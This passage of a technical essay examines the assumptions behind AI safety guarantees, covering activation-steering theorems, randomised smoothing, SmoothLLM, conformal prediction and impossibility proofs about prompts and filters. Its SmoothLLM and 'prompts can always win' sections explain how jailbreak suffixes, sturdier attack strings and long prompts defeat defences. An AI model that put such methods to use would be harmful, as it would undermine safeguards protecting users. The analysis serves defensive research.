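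The choice of questions is a bigger limitation, because Theorem 1 concerns requests that bear on the steered behaviour rather than the exam questions covered by Theorem 2. The closest evidence for such requests is the cluster measurement on harmful instructions. Wolf and colleagues report that the groups in that measurement separate faster in some ranges of the coefficient than in others, so the growth isn't proportional. A line drawn beneath the whole curve still gives a valid lower bound on the growth, but only over the range they measured.

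They also argue that the theorems don't need the shift to be proportional to the coefficient, only to increase with it. If the margin holds, a larger shift does raise the lower bound on behaviour. But getting a score arbitrarily close to perfect, as in Corollary 1, requires a shift that grows without limit. An increasing shift may not do this. For example, $1 - e^{-r_e}$ always increases with $r_e$ but never reaches 1.

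### Why the shift stops growing

In Llama and most other current language models, the shift is bounded because a normalisation layer rescales the hidden representation just before the multiplication by $U$. Llama's version divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which makes its length $\sqrt d$, or about 72 for the 5,120 coordinates of Llama 2 13B. It then multiplies each coordinate by a weight fixed in training. The length of the result has an upper bound $R$, which is at most $\sqrt d$ times the largest of those weights.

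Steering changes the input to this layer, but the output still has length at most $R$. Two vectors of length at most $R$ are at most $2R$ apart, so $|\delta| \le 2R$ at any coefficient, and Assumption 1 is certainly false for coefficients above $2R/\lambda$. Before the proof of Theorem 1 brings in Assumption 1, its floor is

$$B \ge \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\Delta|\delta| + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right).$$

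Since $|\delta|$ cannot exceed $2R$, the guaranteed behaviour cannot exceed

$$\tanh(\Delta R + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0),$$

however strong the steering.

If $\Delta R$ is 3, the best possible floor for a prompt that starts at −0.5 is 0.985, slightly below the 0.99 in the earlier worked example. For a prompt that an attacker has pushed to −0.9999, it is −0.96. With the cap, the theorem therefore offers no adequate coefficient against some attacks. How strong an attack must be for this to happen depends on $\Delta R$, which Wolf and colleagues do not estimate.

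If we define the final representation as the vector before normalisation, it can move any distance, but the scores no longer equal $U$ times the representation, so the first line of the proof fails.

A two-dimensional picture shows what happens to size and direction together. Let the unsteered representation be (1, 0), let steering add $r$ along the second axis, and rescale the result to length 1. (The second coordinate is then the function $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ from above.)

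| Coefficient | Shift if proportional | Actual shift | Turn in its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 3° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 13° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 23° |
| 3 | 3 | 1.17 | 36° |
| 10 | 10 | 1.34 | 42° |

The shift levels off at 1.41 and its direction turns by up to 45°, because the change increasingly consists of removing the original (1, 0), the model's representation of the prompt.

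Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the general result that if software adds $\alpha v$ at every position in the text, the scores approach $U$ times the normalised steering vector as $\alpha$ grows. Each later layer normalises its input, so it can add only a bounded amount. If the limiting scores favour refusal, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the model refuse requests for bread recipes as well as bomb recipes.

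So the claim that large enough steering guarantees an aligned answer to any attack takes an assumption about small coefficients and applies it at large ones. The same is true of the very low ceilings on helpfulness at coefficients of 21 and 64, since Theorem 2 also replaces $|\delta|$ with $\lambda r_e$. (Theorem 3 does limit the coefficient, but to keep stray tokens in check, which has nothing to do with linearity.)

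### Measured response curves

A single token's probability can rise and then fall even when every score changes in exact proportion to the steering coefficient, so a curve with this shape doesn't prove that linearity has failed. Suppose "Sure", "Sorry" and "No" start with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. The probability of "Sorry" is 12% without steering, 33% at a coefficient of 2 and 12% again at 4, because "No" overtakes it. The combined probability of the two refusals rises from 13% to 67% to 98%.

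Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is normal in their simplified model, where scores are exactly linear in the coefficient and there is no normalisation. Nearly every token's probability has a single peak. Tokens in the steered concept peak later than the others, and only the tokens most strongly associated with the steering direction keep becoming more probable. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve.

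On eleven real models, single tokens showed the predicted peaks. To measure whole concepts, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. These curves were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, the most probable token at high strength was a dash or a full stop, and the answers degenerated. Theorem 1 divides answers into aligned and misaligned, so it has no category for output such as a string of dashes.

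Longer answers make such failures more visible. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to talking like a pirate, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers. Expression of the trait rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the largest coefficients. A few formatting behaviours, however, benefited from stronger steering. In a test with the "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients before quality collapsed, so the usable range depends on the vector as well as the model.

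The range of steering strengths over which linearity holds also differs from one kind of question to another. Bigelow and colleagues, whose S-curve fitted well over a moderate range, report that the linear effect on the log-odds breaks down at larger strengths, and that the threshold depends on the dataset. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) examines single inputs, using steering that makes a model switch from English to Chinese. Choosing the strength separately for each input worked better than the best fixed strength, and the advantage was larger on text unlike the data used for tuning. For some inputs, mainly unfinished words, no strength made the model switch. The assumptions behind a guarantee that some coefficient always works would have to exclude such inputs.

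Effective steering vectors can be much larger than the changes a model makes on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested a Qwen model on turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. They gave each model examples with scrambled answers and then correct ones, and measured how far the hidden representation moved at the steered layer. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of the natural change, they had almost no effect.

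These results give little evidence of a strong nonlinearity. The full-size vector in Qwen achieved 0.544 of a reference effect. If the response were proportional, a vector one 77th as long would achieve 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. In Llama, proportionality predicts 0.032 and they measured 0.017, so the response there is somewhat nonlinear. Two points are weak evidence, but in Qwen they are consistent with an average response that stays proportional over a wide range.

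The two models differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length, including one built for a different task, had slightly more effect than the intended vector, while a random one had much less. In Llama, only the intended vector worked. A plot of size against coefficient would not have shown this difference.

### Leaving the states that prompts produce

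A push 77 times the natural change may put the model in a state that no text could produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering almost always has this effect. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many hidden representations in a continuous space, and a shifted point will miss all of them with probability 1. Mishra et al. extend the proof to steering vectors computed from averages of the model's own activations.

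They also ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden representations by trying every token at each position. On three models with at most about a billion parameters, it recovered the original prompts from unsteered representations but failed at the first token with steered ones.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't mark the end of the linear range, because it applies even to a steering coefficient of 0.0001, which is too small to change the model's answers. Whether linearity holds depends on how far steered states are from natural ones, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to later work. Their result still matters for testing because it means that curvature measurements on unsteered prompts, however many, never sample the states in which a steered model operates.

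If natural representations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average representations of the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. Moving in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside of the loop. The model's probability then jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes become more likely than any day. Moving along the loop instead shifts the model's answer through the days in order. The same held for months, and for letters and ages, which form open curves.

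For Theorem 1, this means a coefficient halfway to a good one may be worse than no steering. The tasks suit curved paths, though, because their answers have a known order. Nobody has shown that refusal and compliance are the ends of such a curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved method helps most where representations are strongly curved, so a team would want to measure the curvature first.

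The result also depends on where the team measures the effect. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares straight and curved steering with a linear probe, a classifier that reads a single direction, and finds a difference of about $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error. Changes outside that direction don't affect the probe, and the two paths have the same endpoints. The difference can appear only after the change passes through the remaining nonlinear layers.

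### Training as a straight line

Theorists use the same expansion to study training, with the network's weights $\theta$ in place of the steering coefficient. Around the initial weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

If this is accurate, training with squared error depends on the network only through the neural tangent kernel,

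$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0),$$

which measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. With very small steps at learning rate $\eta$, the vector of training errors after time $t$ is $e^{-\eta K t}$ times the initial one. It shrinks to zero if all the eigenvalues of $K$ are positive. This is a remarkable thing to be able to prove about a neural network, and it makes the outcome of training predictable.

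The condition is that $K$ hardly changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that this holds in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given a particular scaling of the weights. The condition can fail in a network with two weights, $f = abx$. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.1 and the network is trained to output 1 at $x = 1$, the linear approximation predicts that both weights must rise to 5.05, where the actual output would be 25.5. The weights actually need to reach only 1, and $K = a^2 + b^2$ grows a hundredfold on the way. If both weights start at 10 and the target is 101, they barely move and the approximation is very accurate.

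Real networks are often closer to the first case. In 2019 Arora and colleagues computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. It correctly classified about 77% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, which is impressive for a fixed kernel but about 6 percentage points below an ordinary network of the same design. A network that behaves like this kernel hardly changes its hidden representations during training, so a safety theorem that assumes this behavior would describe a model without the learned features that steering uses.

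Fine-tuning is a more promising case, because a trained model's weights may need to move only a little. Malladi and colleagues found in 2023 that the kernel often described language model fine-tuning well when the task was phrased as predicting a missing word. Kunda and colleagues instead make the model more linear by penalising estimates of the curvature when they combine several fine-tuned weight changes. They report that this makes steering vectors more accurate. Because the penalty uses sampled inputs and directions, it lowers the typical error but does not bound the worst-case error.

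### Deleting training data

Suppose someone asks a company to delete their records, and the company would rather not retrain its model from scratch. Influence functions estimate what retraining would have done. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all $N$ examples. Giving example $z$ slightly more weight in training moves the optimum at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Removing the example is the same as reducing its weight by $1/N$, so the predicted change is

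$$\theta_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac1N H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The simplest model is an average. If ten numbers have a mean of 5 and we delete a 14, the formula predicts that the mean falls by 0.9. It actually falls by 1. With 1,000 numbers, the prediction is off by only 0.1% of the actual change, because deleting one number affects the mean less.

The derivation requires a single best set of weights, at which $H$ is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction). Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) explain in *Steering by Influence* why large networks break both conditions. Many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and training usually stops before reaching any of them, so $H$ may have no inverse. The standard fix is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation of $H$ with no downward curvature, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is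 now a small positive number that the engineer chooses.

Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the repaired formula predicts the effect of changing a training example's weight while keeping the model close to its current parameters and predictions. But someone who asks for deletion wants to know about a model that never saw their data, which the formula does not predict. In direct tests, Basu and colleagues also found in 2020 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

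Influence functions are still used on large models to rank examples. Grosse and colleagues applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found, for instance, that stories about human survival strongly influenced an answer about an AI being shut down. Dixon and colleagues use them to weight the examples used to build a steering intervention, and report better control of toxicity and truthfulness than with equal weights. A ranking can be useful even when the predicted changes are 50% too large or too small, but errors of that size would invalidate a deletion guarantee.

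Certified removal is the guarantee proper. Guo and colleagues defined it in 2020 by comparing two random procedures: training on everything and then removing $z$, or training without $z$ from the start. For every set $T$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(\text{train, then remove } z, \text{ gives a model in } T)}{\Pr(\text{train without } z \text{ gives a model in } T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

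With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other, so an observer can hardly tell which the company used. The method takes one step, similar to the influence formula. Taylor's theorem bounds the remaining error, and random noise added to the training objective hides it. Errors from repeated deletions add up, so the company eventually has to retrain.

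The proof needs a strongly convex loss, such as that of logistic regression with a suitable penalty. Deep networks don't have one, so Guo and colleagues applied their method to a final linear layer on top of a network trained on public data or with its own privacy protection. If the lower layers were trained on the deleted records without such protection, the certificate doesn't cover what they learned from those records.

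In 2025 Koloskova and colleagues published a certified method for neural networks that avoids the expansion by fine-tuning the model on the remaining data with added noise. It doesn't assume convexity or a limit on curvature, because the noise gradually erases the difference between the two starting points. However, the amount of noise needed for a strong certificate can damage the model.

### Marking the usable range

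For steering, the first step is to choose a meaningful unit for the coefficient. Wolf and colleagues' coefficient of 2.5 multiplies vectors of length 1 added at many layers, while Bas and Novak's coefficients multiply a raw difference of averages at a single layer, so the two papers' coefficients aren't comparable. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) scales the added vector by the typical size of a coordinate in the model's hidden representations, which is a sensible convention.

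The team then runs each held-out query without steering and at a series of coefficients, from very small to well beyond the one it plans to use. At each coefficient it computes the shift in the final representation, after normalisation, and plots three things separately for every query:

- the length of the shift divided by the coefficient, which should stay flat if Assumption 1 holds;
- the cosine between the shift and the shift at the smallest coefficient, which should stay near 1;
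- the smallest gap in score change between any aligned token and any misaligned one, which should keep growing.

The usable range ends at the coefficient where any query first exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. In the two-dimensional example, a 10% tolerance on the first plot ends the range at a coefficient of about 0.56. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a further limit, the strength at which a few tokens have nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. Below that limit, they would choose the strength that expresses the concept most without losing more than a set amount of quality.

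A company that will use only one coefficient does not need Assumption 1. If $m$ is the smallest gap measured at that coefficient, the proof of Theorem 1 gives $B \ge \tanh(m/2 + \operatorname{arctanh}B_0)$ directly. For queries the company has already run, this bound adds nothing, because the scores already give the exact value of $B$. For new queries, the bound is only as reliable as the evidence that their gaps are at least $m$. Linearity is useful for predicting behavior at untested coefficients, and the sweep shows how far those predictions can extend.

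Sometimes no range of steering strengths is usable. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* looked for strengths that would change how readily a model acts without changing how well it distinguishes cases that call for action from those that don't. For one of its 16 models, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, no strength left that ability to distinguish cases unchanged.

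## Checking assumptions about attackers and data

The steering theorems depend on facts about the inside of a network. Some other guarantees assume almost nothing about the network but depend on what attackers do and where the data come from.

### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Randomised smoothing, a defence backed by a proof, adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the copies through the network and returns the most common prediction.

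Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote withstands. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network puts a noisy copy in the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The winner cannot change if the attacker's alteration is shorter than

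$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is $0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33)$, or about 1.16.

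The proof is easiest to see with two classes. Altering the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. All we know about the network is that it puts 99% of the original cloud in class A, so we look for the network that fits this fact and loses the most votes when the cloud moves. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, because the cloud then heads straight for the boundary. Its vote for class A after the move is

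$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, the worst-case network still gives the original class 63% of the votes after a move of length 1, exactly half at 1.16, and 39% at 1.3. Every other network consistent with the vote shares at the original input gives that class at least as many votes, so the theorem needs no assumption about how the network works. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

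A useful radius still requires a suitable network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At the smallest distance compared, one smoothing method certified correct answers for 70% of test images when the training data included noisy images. Without them, the theorem still held, but the method certified only 10%, which is what guessing would achieve.

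### What the radius covers

Cohen and colleagues explain that an alteration of length 1 could change one pixel by all 255 levels of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A standard input from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If an attacker raises every number by one level, the alteration has length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.52. That is outside the certified radius of 1.16, though nobody could see the difference. This change probably wouldn't fool the classifier, but the certificate doesn't rule that out.

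The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker rather than the network. The threat model limits the attacker to alterations up to a certain length, but a real attacker can rotate or shift the image, or put a sticker on the object before anyone photographs it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They also give a conversion for an attacker who may change every value by up to a fixed amount. The certified amount is $R$ divided by the square root of the number of values, or about three quarters of one brightness level in the example.

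Their main objection is that a wrong answer can be certified, because the certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get a certificate for every image. More seriously, if an attacker has altered an image before it arrives, the software may certify the wrong class. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting only certified answers that match the true label, but a deployed system doesn't have the true label.

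Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may harm security, because operators could drop other defences and attackers could use published radii to guide their search. Operators can deal with the danger from attackers by keeping the radii private. It is plausible that operators would drop other defences, but Cullen and colleagues present no measurements of how operators behave.

An attacker can also force the software to abstain often while staying inside the radius. The software counts only a sample of votes and abstains when the sample is too close to call, so the attacker can do this by pushing the vote towards a tie, without changing the true winner.

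### What certificates cost

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by sampling. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was false. Answering without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. At radius 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of photographs, and the noise reduced ordinary accuracy to 67%. At radius 3, those figures were 12% and 44%.

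Newer methods are much faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports nearly ten times faster certification than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The speedup comes from replacing most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. This brings back an assumption about the network, like the local linearity assumed in steering. Anyone who relies on these certificates should check how the method accounts for the error of the linear approximation.

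*LipNeXt* (2026) takes another route. It describes networks with up to billions of parameters whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, so their certificates need no sampling and carry no statistical error. The paper argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. This seems to overstate the problem. If all $n$ noisy copies agree, the software can conclude that $p_A$ is at least $a^{1/n}$, where $a$ is the permitted chance of a false certificate. Reducing $a$ from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. An attacker who ignores the distance limit is a far bigger worry than one false certificate in a thousand, and certificates without sampling have the same distance limit. (They can also fail if the computer's rounding departs from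 the exact arithmetic of the proof.)

### SmoothLLM

Language models have a similar weakness. An automated search can find a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SmoothLLM* that a few typing errors usually stop these strings from working. Their defence copies the prompt $N$ times, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each copy, and runs every copy through the model. A separate judge labels each response as harmful or harmless. The defence then returns one of the responses with the majority label, and a tie counts as harmless.

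If each copy independently gives a harmless response with probability $p$, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, p^t (1-p)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this probability is 0.99 if $p$ is 0.8, but 0.37 if $p$ is 0.4. With 20 copies, it rises to 0.999 in the first case and falls to 0.24 in the second, because voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely. Independence is safe to assume because the defender makes the random changes.

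The value of $p$ is less certain, because it depends on the attacker's string. Robey and colleagues assume that the string is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Then $p$ is the probability that at least $k$ of the random changes land in the string, which can be calculated by counting. For example, if the software randomly changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt whose last 100 characters are the attack string, an average of 10 changes land in the string.

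| $k$ | One copy is harmless | Ten-copy vote succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58% | 80% |
| 12 | 25% | 8% |

An attacker who finds a string that survives 11 changes instead of 7 reduces the guarantee from near certainty to 8%. The defender can choose the number of copies and the percentage of characters to change, but $k$ depends on the string the attacker chooses.

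In the experiments, the best-known automated search succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against Vicuna, an open chat model, and on about half against Llama 2. When the defence swapped characters in more than six copies of each prompt, both rates fell below 1%. Robey and colleagues also built attacks designed to get past the defence, but they did no better than the ordinary ones. The defence worked less well against attacks that reword the request persuasively, only about halving their success rates on Vicuna and GPT-4.

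The defence multiplies the number of model runs by $N$ and reduces the quality of ordinary answers. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by returning the model's answer to the unchanged prompt when the vote comes out harmless. The certificate can't cover this variant, because the certificate's premise is that the unchanged prompt produces a harmful answer. They report that the variant was similarly robust in experiments, so the description may leave out a step.

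### Replacing the instability assumption

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) argue that $k$-instability rarely holds. They produced attack prompts from 500 harmful requests using two methods: an automated search for strings and persuasive rewording by another language model. They then tested the prompts on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. As they changed more characters in the prompts, the attack success rate fell exponentially and levelled off above zero.

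The smooth decline is weaker evidence against strict instability than it looks, because the average over many strings would also decline smoothly if every string were $k$-unstable but each had its own $k$. The level at the end of the curve is better evidence, since it stays above zero and strict instability would bring the average to zero. Some of that remainder may be measurement error, however. Robey and colleagues found that heavily garbled prompts often made the model reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several judges count this reply as a harmful answer.

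In place of strict instability, Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that once at least $k$ characters of the string have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that one copy is harmless is then at least

$$p \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes land in the string}),$$

and the vote works as before. To choose the numbers, they fit the curve $ae^{-bk} + c$ to the measured success rates. For the automated search on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the curve falls below 5% at $k = 6$. In the 240-character example, $p$ is then at least 0.93, and a ten-copy vote succeeds over 99.99% of the time.

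This is an improvement because a team can measure $\varepsilon$. It also shows where the defence stops working. When the software changes a block of adjacent characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve for Llama 2 levels off at 4.3% and falls below 5% only at $k = 28$. A block of 24 characters can't contain 28 changes, so the certificate isn't available at that setting.

The definition of $\varepsilon$ concerns a single string, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose 100 strings have an average success rate of 5% after six or more changes. If each string succeeds 5% of the time, voting almost eliminates the risk. If 95 of them never succeed and 5 always do, voting does nothing against those 5, however many copies the defence uses. An attacker who finds those 5 will use only them. A proper check would run each string many times with fresh random changes and report the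 worst string's success rate as well as the average.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge several limits, including that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that the fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt while the defence is running. Attacks that work through the meaning of a request, or over several turns of conversation, depend less on exact characters. In their tests, persuasive rewordings lost effectiveness more slowly than gibberish strings and levelled off higher. A certificate calibrated on gibberish strings gives no figure for protection against these attacks.

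### Conformal prediction

Not every bad input comes from an attacker, and many statistical guarantees concern ordinary users.

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee, a team takes, say, 99 questions with known answers that the model has not trained on. It gives each question a score that is higher when the model's prediction was further from the right answer, for example 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that answer. The team uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the software returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

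The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. With $n$ calibration questions and a permitted error rate $a$, the threshold is the score ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$. A bad model gives the same coverage as a good one but with larger sets, and a set that contains every possible answer is useless.

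The condition is exchangeability, which means reordering the old and new questions would not change the probability of seeing them. It is slightly weaker than independence, but it fails as soon as the mix of users changes. Suppose a medical chatbot has 90% coverage, and after release a fifth of its questions come from a new group, such as parents asking about infants, for whom coverage is 50%. Overall coverage falls to $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\%$, or 82%, which is still far above the parents' 50%.

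Coverage can vary between groups of users even when the assumption holds, because the theorem guarantees only an average. For example, it allows 95% coverage for 90% of users and 45% for the other 10%, which averages to exactly 90%. Teams can calibrate separately for groups they know about if they have enough labelled questions from each.

Researchers have adapted the method to free text, where nobody can list every possible answer. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto split a model's response into separate claims and deleted the least certain ones until the rest were all correct with a chosen probability. They achieved probabilities of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. In 2025, Chen, Shen and colleagues proposed a related method for controlling the worst part of a model's output, such as its most toxic answers, by calibrating an automated score against human ratings.

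Work on changed data confirms that the condition matters. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) treated exam subjects from MMLU as different domains. With standard conformal prediction, coverage often fell below the guaranteed level when the calibration questions came from other subjects. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new prompt made coverage more reliable. Another 2025 method, *SConU*, tests whether a new question is too unusual for the calibration set and, if so, does not apply the guarantee. Both methods are sensible, but they rely on measuring how similar or unusual a question is, and those measurements can fail on a new kind of question.

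Exchangeability is one of the easier assumptions to monitor. Each month, a team can draw 500 live questions at random, have experts answer them and count how often the prediction set contains the expert's answer. If coverage were still 90%, the count would be about 450, with a standard deviation of about 7. If coverage had fallen to 82%, the count would be about 410, too large a drop to attribute to chance. This check can detect gradual changes in the user population but gives little protection against an attacker, who can send a thousand unusual questions in the hour after the system passes.

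### Generalisation bounds for language models

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In the simplest version, the model can be compressed to $K$ bits and the training data are $n$ independent examples with losses between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-a$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{(K\ln 2 + \ln(1/a))/(2n)}$. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each has 28 billion bits. With a trillion examples, the bound is about 0.10. With ten billion it is about 0.99, which is effectively vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. Lotfi and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds for language models, and in 2024 extended them to a compressed Llama 2 70B with a method that does not need the tokens to be independent. This is impressive, because such bounds were vacuous for large networks for years, and audits have found many informal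 measures of generalisation unreliable. But the results only bound the average error in predicting the next token of text like the training text. A model that gave dangerous instructions in one answer out of 10,000 would have almost the same average error as one that never did, and an attacker's prompts do not come from the training distribution. The bounds are therefore evidence that a model has learned more than it memorised, but they have almost no bearing on whether it is safe.

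### Proofs that prompts can always win

Impossibility theorems are conditional too, so their premises deserve the same scrutiny as those of guarantees.

Before their work on steering, Wolf and his co-authors proved that long enough prompts can misalign a model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

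$$P = w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}.$$

The weight $w$ may be tiny. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which component is writing. If a sentence is ten times as likely under the bad component, reading it multiplies that component's odds by ten. The theorem assumes that sentences drawn from the bad component add at least $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, and that the bad component's expected behaviour score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. There is then a prompt of

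$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1w + \ln\frac1\epsilon + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model scores below $\gamma + \epsilon$. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $w$, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/\beta$ sentences.

In the experiments on Llama 2 models, estimates of $\ln(1/w)$ ranged from 18 to 30 and estimates of $\beta$ from 5 to 20. If $\ln(1/w)$ is 20, the bad component has a weight of about two in a billion. At that weight, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, five sentences are enough if $\beta$ is 5, and two if it is 20. Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the bad component. Prompts sampled from this copy misaligned the chat version of Llama 2 13B within a few sentences, on traits such as agreeableness.

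The theorem depends on four conditions.

- The bad component must behave badly after every prompt. The abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, within the framework's limits, and those limits matter a great deal. Imagine a model that ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand at random. The behaviour has a finite probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply, because no component with a fixed positive weight behaves badly throughout.
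- The two components must remain distinguishable as the prompt grows. If the evidence per sentence fades, the attacker needs a longer prompt, and if it fades fast enough the theorem guarantees no successful prompt.
- The model must accept a prompt of the required length. The paper acknowledges that a length limit could in theory act as a safeguard.
- Nothing else may intervene. The theorem describes a fixed model that responds to a prompt, without steering, an output filter or a person who reads the logs.

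If any of these assumptions fails, the attack may still work. Many people have jailbroken language models without checking whether the models were mixtures, and those demonstrations are better evidence of vulnerability than the theorem. The theorem adds a reason to expect that making bad behaviour rarer will not be enough by itself to prevent attacks.

### Proofs about filters and verification

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen prompts to an untrusted model. They prove that for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems cannot be solved quickly, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see its internals. It also uses a model built specially for the proof. A second theorem covers filters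 on the output, including filters more powerful than the model, but it relies on a specially constructed model and a specially constructed definition of harm.

Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model that no such filter can protect, but they don't prove this about any particular model in use. They concede that their model is contrived and reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. That is a fair warning to anyone who sells a filter as adequate for every model. But their conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model goes further than the theorems. A company that runs its own model can inspect the internals or use a slower filter, and then the first theorem no longer applies.

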